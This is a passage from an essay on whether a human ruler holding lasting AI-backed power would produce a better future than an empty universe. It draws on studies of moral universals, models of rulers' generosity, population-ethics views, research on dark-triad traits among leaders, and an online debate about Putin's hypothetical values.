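Those who consider the core thick emphasise how much cultures share beneath their different customs. Brown explains the differences by distinguishing goals from means. Evolution gave people a fairly small number of goals, such as finding a mate, and people can reach each in countless ways. A visitor sees the means but has to infer the goals. Brown also points to the millions of songs, poems, stories and works of art, from many places and periods, that celebrate the attraction between men and women. It is hard to explain them all without a common preoccupation.

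Individual accounts of love also suggest that people share feelings across cultures. Nisa, a !Kung woman from the Kalahari desert, told an ethnographer that a husband's love was "rich, warm and secure", while a lover's was exciting but often fleeting. In a popular Chinese tale from the Song dynasty, Chang Po loses interest in his work because he loves a woman engaged to someone else, and the two elope. Jankowiak and Fischer compare the story to the European legend of Tristan and Isolde. Music seems to be shared too, since Mehr and colleagues found that songs vary mostly within societies, so any one society contains much of the range found across the world.

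People in different countries also seem to agree about which wrongs are worse. In an earlier study that Curry and colleagues summarise in their supplement, people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how far to tolerate a range of offences, how much official punishment each deserved, and how the offences ranked against one another.

Curry drew a strong conclusion from this kind of evidence in This View of Life (2018), an online magazine about evolution. He wrote that there is a common core of universal moral principles and that everyone agrees promoting the common good is right.

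If human beings share this much, a ruler from an unfamiliar culture would build a future whose pleasures, friendships and stories outsiders could recognise as good. This is the strongest support for the ranking from the study of human universals, but it is better evidence of what kinds of things a ruler would want than of how much he would want them or for whom.

### The case for a thin core

Societies can agree that several things are good and still disagree deeply about which matters most. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly it approved or what happened when two values conflicted. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and the study's main result is compatible with a different ranking in every society.

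The researchers' impression was that priorities differed between societies. Family seemed to come before the group in some and after it in others. Some imposed an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others put group unity above revenge. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the study, gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father. Wong doubts that there is always one correct way to settle such conflicts.

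A single word can also cover very different practices. Respect for property was the most common of the seven values, appearing in 90% of the societies, but societies disagreed about who could own what. Curry and colleagues note that property included land, movable goods and, in some places, other people. A ruler and a slave who wanted to be free could both endorse respect for property and still disagree about whether a person can be owned.

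People can similarly disagree about what is fair. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other and then divided the earnings. Each player thought the rule that paid them more was fairer, so the one who had done more work favoured dividing the money in proportion to work, while the other favoured equal shares.

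In the related *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran games of this kind in small-scale societies. Curry and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people in many cultures choose equal shares, although offers differed considerably between societies. Unlike the first player in this game, a ruler with obedient AI would decide alone, and nobody could refuse his offer.

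Curry and colleagues' theory gives another reason to expect a ruler's values to shift. It predicts that people will rank moral values according to which problems of cooperation they face. In reply to Bloom's point that some people reject supposedly universal values, they ask whether people are more likely to reject a value when they don't face the corresponding problem, as with people who have few family commitments. A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation would face almost none of these problems, so his moral values might weaken if they depended on needing other people.

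The counterargument is that evolved wants can outlast the conditions that produced them. Brown's example is obesity. People evolved to seek food before processed food existed, and they keep eating when it is plentiful. A ruler might likewise still love his children and want friends after he no longer needed anyone's help. But Brown compares some modern behaviour to that of zoo animals, which act on their old drives in bizarre ways because their surroundings have changed. Lasting power backed by AI would change a ruler's surroundings far more than processed food has changed ours, so his wants might remain recognisably human while what he did to satisfy them became very strange.

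A thin core could still support the ranking if nearly everyone preferred a future with flourishing people in it to an empty one, even while disagreeing about family, fairness and freedom. Most people would probably state this preference if asked. But the cross-cultural studies tested how people treat relatives, neighbours and rivals who already exist, and a person can be devoted to everyone he knows without wanting to bring billions of strangers into being.

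## Whether selfish rulers would create many flourishing lives

A ruler can love his daughter, his orchestra and his country without ever considering whether anyone lives in the next galaxy. The third premise requires that his wants still benefit other people, and by enough to outweigh the harm he does. Defenders of the ranking see several ways this could happen. He may want company and admirers, want descendants, be a patriot, or have so much that he could be generous while giving up very little. These motives differ in how many people they would require and how well those people would have to live.

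### Company, applause and country

One participant in the discussion of Davidson's note argued that once people have met their physical needs, almost everything else they want involves other people. For example, they want to be loved unconditionally, to prove something to a rival, or to have everyone cower before them. A ruler can have none of this in an empty world, so this participant expected even a very bad ruler to keep other humans around. Another commenter responded to the example of cowering by saying that dictators commonly get what they want from people by frightening them.

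In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka grants that Putin probably loves being adored, but thinks adoration doesn't require the admirers to suffer and is probably slightly worse if they do. This is plausible if a ruler wants people to love him, but less plausible if he wants deference, which frightened subjects can give as well as happy ones.

Friendship and applause also give a ruler only limited reason to create more people. Nobody can keep up with a million friends, and a singer who delights in a crowd of fifty thousand would hardly be a thousand times more delighted by fifty million. Patriotism extends to more people, because a patriot cares about compatriots he will never meet. Habryka expects patriotic leaders to want their country to prosper and its values to spread, and a ruler who wanted his nation's way of life on other planets would need people there to live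 it. One commenter thought Putin would care slightly about ethnic Russians, and that this would be enough to make them fantastically wealthy once AI did the work, but would not assume the same of every world leader. Patriotism does little for foreigners, and may do them great harm if the ruler's idea of national greatness requires an enemy.

Another commenter divided wants into those a person would drop if they stopped feeling good and those a person would keep. Most people who watch films would stop if they no longer enjoyed them, but parents go on looking after their children through long stretches they don't enjoy. A ruler who wants company only because it feels good might ask his AI for the feeling instead, and would then have no use for other people. Philosophers and AI researchers call this *wireheading*, after the idea of wiring an electrode into the brain's pleasure centres. Habryka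 expects some people to choose it but would be surprised if most did.

### Descendants

Habryka puts more weight on children, and the arithmetic supports him if each generation is larger than the last. A family that doubled in size every generation would pass 100 billion members after 37 generations, or about 1,100 years if a generation lasts 30 years.

People have not had more children as they became richer. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the American fertility rate fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century, and the United States would now have over a billion people if the rate had stayed above four. Nearly everyone wants children, but if couples want only two, the population stays level and does not grow to fill other planets. Growth might eventually resume, since families that want many children leave more descendants, who may inherit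 that wish. Forethought describes a similar process, in which free choices about saving and having children gradually favour people who care about the distant future. It warns that this process may not have time to work if someone settles the major decisions early.

If a ruler stays in power for a very long time, the outcome depends on whether he lets his descendants decide for themselves. If he does, his own tastes soon matter much less, because people with friends, partners and ambitions of their own will shape most of the future. But heirs are potential rivals, and a ruler who expects to live for a million years doesn't need a successor and may prefer not to have one.

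### Generosity that costs almost nothing

A very rich ruler might give away most of his wealth even if he cares very little about other people. According to Forethought, what people want for themselves usually matters less to them the more they have, whereas concern for others fades more slowly, and for some people not at all. At some level of wealth, one more palace is worth less to the ruler than the small satisfaction of helping somebody.

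Suppose a ruler has R = 10^12 (a trillion) units of resources and keeps x of them. He values what he keeps at ln(x), the natural logarithm of x, which means that every doubling adds the same amount to his satisfaction. He values each unit that he gives to others at a small fixed amount, w. He chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

ln(x) + w × (R − x)

Keeping one more unit adds about 1/x to the first part and subtracts w from the second. He therefore keeps units until 1/x falls to w, at x = 1/w, and gives away the rest. If 1/w is larger than R, he never reaches that point and keeps everything.

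| How the ruler values giving | What he keeps for himself | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (10^-6) per unit | 1 million units | 99.9999% |
| 10^-11 per unit | 100 billion units | 90% |
| 10^-13 per unit | Everything | Nothing |
| Logarithmically, with a weight of 0.01 | 99% | About 1% |
| 10^-6 per unit, but he values shrines to himself at 2 × 10^-6 | 500,000 units, with the rest spent on shrines | Nothing |

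The first three rulers have *scope-sensitive* concern, meaning that helping twice as many people seems twice as good to them. They give more as they get richer. The ruler at 10^-13 gives nothing out of a trillion units, but if he had 10^24 he would keep ten trillion and give away the rest. For the ruler in the fourth row, each additional gift matters less than the last, just as each additional comfort of his own does, so he maximises ln(x) + 0.01 × ln(R − x). He gives away 1/101 of his wealth however rich he becomes.

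Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *No Easy Eutopia* that people could eventually affect at most 20 billion galaxies, so even 1% would be 200 million. But if a ruler's concern for others fades as they give more, that may well be because they care about people who are already alive, who need less and less. Such a ruler might make eight billion people extremely rich without creating any more people. Much would then depend on whether the eight billion were free to spend their wealth on children and settlements of their own.

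A critic in the discussion of Davidson's note doubted that people ever feel they have enough. Two hundred years ago it would have been laughable to call air conditioning a basic need, and someone as rich as Jeff Bezos may now see staff to clean his mansion as one. But rising standards alone don't defeat the generosity argument. If the ruler in the first row came to value his own comforts a thousand times as much, he would keep a billion units, still only 0.1% of the total.

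The last row is more damaging because, as Forethought points out, selfish wants can be scope-sensitive too. Someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of himself as possible. He might collect galaxies as others collect coins, build ever more shrines to himself, or insist on larger works of art than a rival has. A ruler with such wants uses everything beyond his ordinary comforts on whichever one gives the highest fixed return on resources, so a tiny difference between two returns decides how nearly all the resources are used. Forethought therefore accepts that most of the universe would go to the wants that weaken most slowly as they receive more resources, but sees no guarantee that these would be kind. It adds that today's billionaires give away only a modest part of their income.

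### A small court and an empty universe

Thane Ruthenis describes a ruler who wants both company and continued life. A small circle of people is enough company, but his wish to go on living is harder to satisfy. He has no reason to settle distant stars, so he stores most of the matter and energy he can reach to prolong his own life.

Thane Ruthenis offered this picture in reply to Habryka's argument that a ruler who enjoyed terrorising people would probably be content with a few victims rather than galaxies full of them. Ruthenis argued that a very selfish ruler's wish for other people to exist might be limited in the same way. The terror and the flourishing would then be on about the same scale, and the total value could be lower than that of an empty universe. To keep the flourishing large and the cruelty small, Habryka needs a reason to think that people's kinder wants are more scope-sensitive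 than their crueller ones. His reply about children gives one, since cruelty doesn't multiply by itself as families do, but that reply has the weaknesses already described.

When a commenter worried about a ruler who was indifferent to the suffering of some group, Habryka answered that complete indifference towards a group usually means that no such group exists, because nobody would make many copies of something he didn't care about. This is an equally good reason to doubt that a ruler who cares only about his court would create vast numbers of neglected people or vast numbers of happy strangers.

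A ruler's small court might still grow into a much larger population. Another participant suspected that Putin might never launch *von Neumann probes*, spacecraft that build copies of themselves and so could settle a galaxy. Habryka found this hard to believe of a competent man with centuries or millennia ahead of him, and thought Putin would have to work hard to keep everything the same. Courtiers also have wants. Some would ask for children, land or a planet of their own, and a ruler who liked them might agree, because he would lose little by giving away distant planets. Habryka also mentioned people who might want only to live out their lives in peace and then die. He hoped that such a person would hand the universe to somebody who cared about it, and conceded that otherwise that person's future would be worth almost nothing.

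### AI companions in place of people

If AI could supply everything a ruler wants from other people, even the ruler's court might include no humans. The commenter who described rising standards of need also argued that developers could train an AI to surpass people in almost any quality that makes someone good company, so that it was funnier, more attractive, braver and friendlier than any human courtier. The commenter considered a silicon mind no less real than a human one, and concluded that a dictator who didn't care about people would have plenty of reason to replace them.

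The participant who had stressed people's need for one another replied that this need is too deep for most people to prefer a machine when they could have a human being. They admitted that the use of character.ai, where people talk to AI characters, is already some hint of the opposite. Neither side offered a study, and how people treat chatbots today may tell us little about a ruler who can design his companions and never has to deal with another human being. Designed companions might also disappoint him, since much of the pleasure of friendship comes from winning over someone who was free to dislike him.

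Whether replacement would be a disaster depends on whether the companions have experiences and enjoy their lives. If they do, a universe full of them is not empty, although humans might have disappeared. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people might own digital minds as they now own software. Owners could then give these minds much worse lives than they might otherwise have had. Some people also think that owning such a being is wrong even if it enjoys its work.

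The companions might also have no experiences at all. Habryka argues that a ruler's wants wouldn't fill the universe with suffering. He compares the ruler's companions to cattle. The ideal cow for producing meat is a mass of fat and muscle cells, or a factory, and neither can suffer. Similarly, a ruler who wanted people only for their admiration would end up with admirers so specialised that they had little capacity for pain. A commenter objected that the argument applies equally to happiness, because an admirer with no unnecessary parts would have no capacity for enjoyment.

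Habryka can answer this for some relationships. Parents who love a child usually want the child to be happy and would feel cheated by a doll that only acted happy, whereas few tormentors care about every detail of what their victims feel. So the ruler's children and closest friends would probably have real inner lives. But a crowd that he wants for its noise might not, and the argument relied on crowds to supply the large numbers of lives.

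### How much good a future has to contain

How much a small or shallow future counts against the ranking depends on one's view of what a good future requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view of value *easygoing* if a wide range of futures come close to the best, and *fussy* if only a narrow range do. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier, which means it is better than a coin toss between the best achievable future and extinction.

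Their test case is *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, free and wonderfully happy, with no war and very little animal suffering. On an easygoing view, this is close to the best possible future. On a *linear* view, where twice as many good lives are twice as good, it is almost worthless compared with what a settled universe could hold. Even a splendid civilisation filling the whole Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of that value.

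The table extends two illustrative values that Moorhouse and MacAskill give for common-sense utopia, 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on an easygoing one. The easygoing column assumes that value levels off with population according to the formula 1 − e^(−n/62), where n is the number of people alive at once, in billions. The table treats all lives as equally good.

| Future | People alive at once | Linear view | Easygoing view |
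|---|---|---|---|
| Small court | 10,000 | One in 100 billion | Less than one in a million |
| A contented Earth | 10 billion | 0.00001 | 0.15 |
| Common-sense utopia | 100 billion | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Best achievable future | As many as resources allow | 1 | 1 |

On an easygoing view, a future in which the ruler leaves Earth's population to flourish is far better than an empty universe, but the small court is not. On a linear view, the first three futures are worth so close to 0 that almost all the value of human rule comes from the chance that the ruler would fill the universe with very good lives. If that chance were 1% and such a future were worth 0.5, it would contribute 0.005, or 50 times as much as a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

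Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible views are fussy, and size is only part of their reason. The best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. If the best experiences are that much better, a universe of merely pleasant lives wastes most of what its resources could have achieved. Views that cap the value of good things can also be fussy. Suppose such a view counts good and bad separately, and one flourishing star system already takes a future more than halfway to the cap. One star system of misery could then subtract just as much value, however many happy galaxies surrounded it. On this view, a ruler's private prisons could make a future much worse even if almost everyone else flourished.

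A future can also fail by doing badly on just one thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by modelling the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average value of the future is only about 0.03. A ruler who scored 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on freedom would produce a future worth about 0.07 (0.9^4 × 0.1).

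They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. Given the figures in the table, anyone with a linear view should prefer a gamble with a 0.1% chance of a near-best future and a 99.9% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will see that as a reason to reject the linear view.

### Good lives as a by-product

If the target is as narrow as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, a ruler who isn't aiming at it would need luck to hit it. Forethought argues that a society could reach a mostly great future that nobody was trying to bring about only by an extraordinary coincidence, unless something connected people's actual aims to that result. The most familiar such connection is trade. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and the baker's regard for their own interest, and people trying to enrich only themselves and their families have made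 the world vastly richer.

Forethought doubts that self-interest would produce the good as reliably as it has produced wealth. People might improve their own lives without creating more good ones, or create digital servants who are useful to them but have poor lives. The best experiences might be open only to minds quite unlike ours, and someone seeking his own happiness would have no reason to make such minds. Self-interest would be much more closely tied to the good if the good were simply the total of everyone's wellbeing and if having a good experience helped people recognise it as good. Forethought sees some merit in both ideas but isn't confident of either.

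Smith's mechanism is even weaker under rule by a few humans. The baker feeds his customers because he needs their money, but a ruler whose machines do all the work doesn't need anyone's money or labour. Other people could pursue their own interests only as far as he let them.

Selfish rulers might produce some valuable things as means to other ends. Almost any large project requires new knowledge and feats of engineering, which may be good in themselves. Forethought replies that people produce less of a thing when they want it only as a means. For example, someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible. This argument also gives little reason to rank rule by a few humans above rule by a misaligned AI, because the AI would need knowledge and engineering for its own projects too.

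These arguments count against a mostly great future, but the third premise requires much less. William MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he has since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. If a future under one ruler had that expected value, it would be far better than an empty universe. But his estimate covers all the ways humanity might survive, and much of his and his colleagues' hope rests on bargains between people with different values.

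In one of Forethought's examples of such a bargain, a majority with ordinary moral views builds its utopia in the Milky Way, a minority who want as much wellbeing as possible take all the other galaxies, and both groups get nearly everything they want. A lone ruler has nobody to bargain with, but the members of a ruling group of ten might bargain with each other, which is a reason to think better of rule by several people than of rule by one. Suppose one person in ten has scope-sensitive concern for others. The chance that a single ruler has it is 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten rulers does is 65% (1 − 0.9^10), if their values are independent. Colleagues who wanted only their own courts might let that person have the distant galaxies in exchange for small concessions.

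People who seize power together have usually chosen one another, so their values are unlikely to be independent. If one of them does care about others, the rest can exploit that when they bargain. Forethought describes how someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a person who loved animals gave up resources. A ruler with no concern for others could make a similar threat to a co-ruler who wanted to use the galaxies to create good lives.

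## Narcissism, psychopathy and who ends up ruling

The second premise of the ranking is that people who seize and hold power keep the shared core, even when they are vain or cruel. Davidson expects a dictator to have dark triad traits, which challenges this premise because one of those traits, psychopathy, involves little capacity to love anyone. How serious the challenge is depends on how often psychopaths gain power and how much ordinary human feeling they still have.

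### Four dark traits

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that people with these traits threaten humanity's long-term future. They added sadism to the dark triad and defined the four traits roughly as follows.

- *Narcissism*: an inflated sense of one's own importance, a strong need for admiration and a lack of empathy.
- *Psychopathy*: callousness, boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
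- *Machiavellianism*: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
- *Sadism*: taking pleasure in making others suffer.

Althaus and Baumann treat each trait as a matter of degree and reserve the word "malevolent" for the few people who enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to secure their position. Many more people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishaps. The traits also tend to occur together. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found substantial correlations among the three triad traits and somewhat higher rates among men. So a ruler's narcissism is some evidence that he is also callous.

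Psychopathy has a callous side, which includes cruelty, grandiosity and manipulation, and an impulsive side, which includes a hot temper and a lack of realistic goals. The standard test, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, scores both. Althaus and Baumann think that callous people with good self-control are probably more dangerous than people who are both callous and impulsive, because they can plan, wait and hide their callousness.

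### How common the traits are

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples containing 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, though the share in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. Studies that used the Checklist gave a combined figure of 1.2%, compared with 5.4% for other instruments, which were mostly questionnaires. With the Checklist, a trained rater interviews the person, consults files and scores 20 items, and a total of 30 out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. The Checklist grew out of research on prisoners and gives points for juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so it may miss a callous person who has never been convicted.

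Estimates of narcissism depend just as much on the definition. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the same subject, cites a survey of 43,093 American adults. In that survey, 6.2% had narcissistic personality disorder if the diagnosis required only one symptom to cause them difficulties, and 1.0% if it required every symptom to do so.

| Trait and group | Estimated share | 95% confidence interval |
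|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all samples and tests | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Psychopathy, Checklist only | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Psychopathy, community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| Psychopathy, university students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Psychopathy, staff of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, one symptom causes difficulties | 6.2% | not given |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, every symptom does | 1.0% | not given |

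The 12.9% for organisations is weak evidence that psychopaths run companies, because it comes from only 668 people in three samples. These were American managers and executives, Australian purchasing professionals, and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom had low-level jobs. The purchasing study counted people as psychopathic if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the norm on a questionnaire. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of an ordinary population would pass that threshold.

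What a ruler wants to do to other people may matter more than whether he meets the criteria for a disorder. *What is malevolence?* reports how more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a short questionnaire on dark traits. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. These percentages are not corrected for how well the respondents represent their countries. People can also easily answer the question about hell with particular enemies in mind, so some who agreed may have wanted revenge without having a general taste for cruelty. But people tend to hide such wishes, so the true shares could be higher.

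### Leaders in business and politics

Leadership researchers distinguish *emergence*, meaning who becomes a leader, from *effectiveness*, meaning how well that person leads. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) analysed 92 studies of psychopathy and found only a weak link with leadership. People with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders. Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that nothing suggested "every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". But the researchers wrote in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that organisations were failing to screen out men with these tendencies at all.

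*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) found that narcissists are also more likely to become leaders, and that their extraversion explains this. Their superiors, peers and subordinates did not rate them as more effective than other leaders, although the narcissists rated themselves more highly. Groups therefore seem to promote narcissists because they make a strong impression, which counts against the idea that people rise to the top mainly through ability.

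Office managers may be a poor guide to people who would seize a state, and there is less evidence on politicians. *What is malevolence?* describes a study in which candidates for German state parliaments answered six questions about dark traits. They scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a scale from 1 to 5. This is a large gap, but the student scores came from a different study. The essay also reports that experts tend to rate American presidents as more narcissistic than the general population, and that presidents with more grandiose narcissism tend to be regarded as greater.

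One weakness of these expert ratings is that the experts know what each president did. Althaus and Baumann suspect a similar bias in their own examples, because journalists and historians may notice dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. Their evidence on Hitler, Stalin and Mao comes mostly from biographies. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed, and his minister Albert Speer said he "loved the film". Althaus and Baumann's claim that Mao enjoyed watching torture relies on a biography that some China scholars have criticised as unfair to him.

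People who dealt with these men often made the opposite mistake. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin. Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann note that these remarks may have been partly diplomatic, but they make it hard to be confident about the private character of any living ruler, including those in the 2026 debate.

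### Competence and callousness

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka accepts that evil people are somewhat more likely to gain power, but argues that most of the selection for top positions must be for competence. He guesses that Putin is more evil than about 90% of people.

Under this argument, a contest could select mostly for competence and still produce an extremely callous winner. Choosing one person out of Russia's roughly 145 million means halving the field about 27 times. Choosing someone from the most evil tenth of the population takes just over three halvings, which leaves nearly 24 for intelligence, stamina, connections and luck. But choosing someone more callous than 999 people in 1,000 takes only about ten. If callousness and ability are unrelated, the other 17 could still select a ruler who is one in 130,000 on everything else combined.

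Even links as weak as those researchers find in offices could have large effects on who gains absolute power. Suppose that one person in a million gains it, that a single normally distributed score determines who does, and that this score correlates with callousness. The correlations below are assumptions.

| Correlation between callousness and success in the climb | Where the average ruler falls in the population | Chance that the ruler is among the most callous 1% |
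|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th percentile | 1% |
| 0.1 | 69th percentile | 3% |
| 0.2 | 84th percentile | 9% |
| 0.3 | 93rd percentile | 19% |
| 0.5 | 99th percentile | 57% |

Habryka's guess about Putin corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. If the weak link from office studies also held for rulers, he would probably be too pessimistic about Putin. But the link is likely stronger in some contests than in others. Althaus and Baumann point out that where politics involves murder and betrayal, people reluctant to do either are at a considerable disadvantage. They also list autocrats who seem to have been more benevolent, including Marcus Aurelius, Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Gorbachev. The first two came to power by succession, without having to win a violent contest. A few examples cannot show how strong the selection is, but these fit the idea that it depends on how a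 ruler gained power.

Habryka is also optimistic because he thinks powerful positions are so competitive that the people in them can't have badly broken minds, which rules out many of the worst possibilities. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) provides some support for this. It pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that psychopathy and Machiavellianism were associated with poorer job performance. *What is malevolence?* adds that psychopathy, especially its impulsive side, is linked to imprisonment and homelessness. A contest that tests competence would probably eliminate people like that, but it would do much less to eliminate callous people who can control themselves, whom Althaus and Baumann fear most.

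### The baseball analogy

In May 2026, one participant in the online debate expected monsters to be over-represented in positions of power, arguing that people rising to power often have to choose between hurting someone and losing a chance at more power. Another participant answered that he was confusing sadism with a willingness to hurt others when it helps. Baseball players have to run to get on base, he said, but it doesn't follow that people who love running have an advantage.

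A defender of the original claim replied that people who love running run more, get better at it and so have a slight advantage. The critic pointed out that time spent running is time not spent on hitting, fielding and pitching, which matter more. Someone who loved running would also be more likely to choose football or athletics. He therefore expected people who love running to be less successful at the highest level of baseball.

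The defender argued that a person who enjoys a rival's defeat gets more out of winning a contest, and so will put more into it. The critic thought this would be a handicap, because someone who puts more into winning than the power is worth has less left for the next contest, and a person who enjoys other people's losses will cooperate badly and get a bad reputation. But he agreed that sadists who want power might seek out positions that let them be cruel.

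Researchers on dark traits, writing for SPSP, draw a similar distinction between people who are aggressive because they can't control their impulses, people who use aggression as a strategy, and people who enjoy it. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which all four dark traits were associated with a stronger desire for power, narcissism and psychopathy most strongly. It warns that sadism may be linked to a desire to dominate because it overlaps with the other traits. On this evidence, the critic was right that a ruthless climb to power does not show that the climber is a sadist.

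The baseball analogy does not ease the worry about callousness, because someone who could not bear to be callous would not last long in a contest for power, just as someone who hated running would not last long in baseball. Thane Ruthenis, the commenter who preferred extinction to Putin's rule, did not think that Putin was the epitome of evil, but thought that such people "end up selected for callousness first and foremost". He thought such a ruler could easily want no more than a small court. Sadism could make a future worse than an empty universe, while callousness on its own is more likely to leave it almost empty. If the baseball argument is right, it reduces the danger from sadism more than the danger from callousness. Since dark traits tend to go together, a contest that selects for callous people will also bring in more sadists than random selection would.

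Participants in the debate disagree less about how common cruel rulers are than their tone suggests. One relative optimist guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the share might be 10% among people who become absolute rulers. Habryka says he is more than 90% confident that Putin would not reshape the universe around people he could terrorise. Both guesses allow a risk of up to about one in ten, close to the one in eleven at which the average turned negative in the earlier example.

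### What each trait leaves intact

A narcissist keeps most of the shared core and needs other people more than most of us do. *What is malevolence?* describes *communal narcissists*, who want others to see them as caring and generous. A ruler like this might want to be the greatest benefactor in history, which would require many people to help. Of the four traits, narcissism probably supports the ranking best. But his kindness would depend on their gratitude. The essay describes a typical narcissist as thinking that only he can save the world and that he has every right to crush those who disagree. Such a ruler could keep many contented admirers while persecuting everyone who doubted him.

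Psychopathy removes more of shared human nature than narcissism does. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose work in the 1940s shaped later tests, described people with charm and apparent intelligence who couldn't love, felt no remorse and had only shallow emotions. A psychopath who fits this description could still enjoy food, sex or music, though perhaps only shallowly, and most of the human traits he kept would benefit only himself. He would mainly lack attachment to other people, which is a serious problem for the ranking because Habryka's best argument for a large population relies on parents' love for their children. A psychopathic ruler might have heirs without caring whether they were happy or had children of their own.

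Few people fit Cleckley's description completely. Habryka thinks people with intact minds are unlikely to lack all concern about suffering, and that even minuscule concern would be enough for a ruler with cosmic resources to avoid causing it by accident. This is plausible, because avoiding accidental suffering would take very little of his resources. Creating good lives on a large scale would take more, and a tiny concern would be enough only if it were scope-sensitive.

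Machiavellianism is mostly about method. Someone can lie and manipulate for the sake of his children, his country or himself, so we can't infer from the trait what he would do with the future. A ruler whom nobody can challenge would have little reason to manipulate anyone. However, Machiavellians tend to think that people are easy to exploit and deserve it, and a ruler who believes that would have little reason to be generous to strangers.

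A sadist could have everything in the shared core, such as love for his family and a taste for paintings, and also want victims. Habryka thinks his argument about specialised admirers who can hardly suffer applies to victims too. But *What is malevolence?* cites experiments suggesting that sadists care whether the other person is really suffering. If so, a sadistic ruler would want victims who could feel pain. It is unknown how many he would want, and the essay lists as an open question whether sadists would want to cause suffering that they could never observe. If they would not, how much one person can watch might limit the number of victims.

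*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an essay on whether bad values could survive careful thought, adds that a sadist would be harder to bargain with than a selfish ruler. A selfish ruler who caused suffering as a side effect might stop in return for some of an altruist's resources, but a sadist wants the suffering for its own sake. This difference matters most when several people share power.

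Dark traits can also coexist with sincere moral beliefs. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he held power. Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons, and at dinner he described the slaughter of animals to put his guests off meat. Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than the personalities of individual leaders. They chose to work on personality partly because far fewer people were working on it. They hoped psychologists could develop tests that clever people can't cheat, which could help screen heads of government and company chiefs. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours lists the problem as "sometimes recommended" and knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities.

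Later work has paid more attention to ideology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A fanatic need not have any dark traits. He might love his children, his people and their music and still believe that unbelievers deserve to suffer. A comment on that essay argues that, unlike fanatics, "pure conquerors" who want only power would have no reason to inflict endless suffering for its own sake and would remain open to reflection and compromise.

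## What holding power does to empathy and moral conduct

A person who takes power with an ordinary capacity for love might gradually lose that capacity. The second premise requires rulers to keep the shared core for as long as they rule, so it depends on what power does to people as well as on who gets it.

Psychologists study how power affects empathy and moral conduct by giving power, or a reminder of it, to people chosen at random. If those people then behave worse than others, the reason can't be that ambitious or callous people sought the power. But most of these experiments have been small and involved only slight power. Several well-known results disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people.

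### Seeing things from someone else's side

Much of this research relies on a *power prime*, a short writing task meant to make people feel powerful or powerless. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues asked some students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. The students then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Of those who had written about having power, 33% drew an E that looked right to themselves but backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others.

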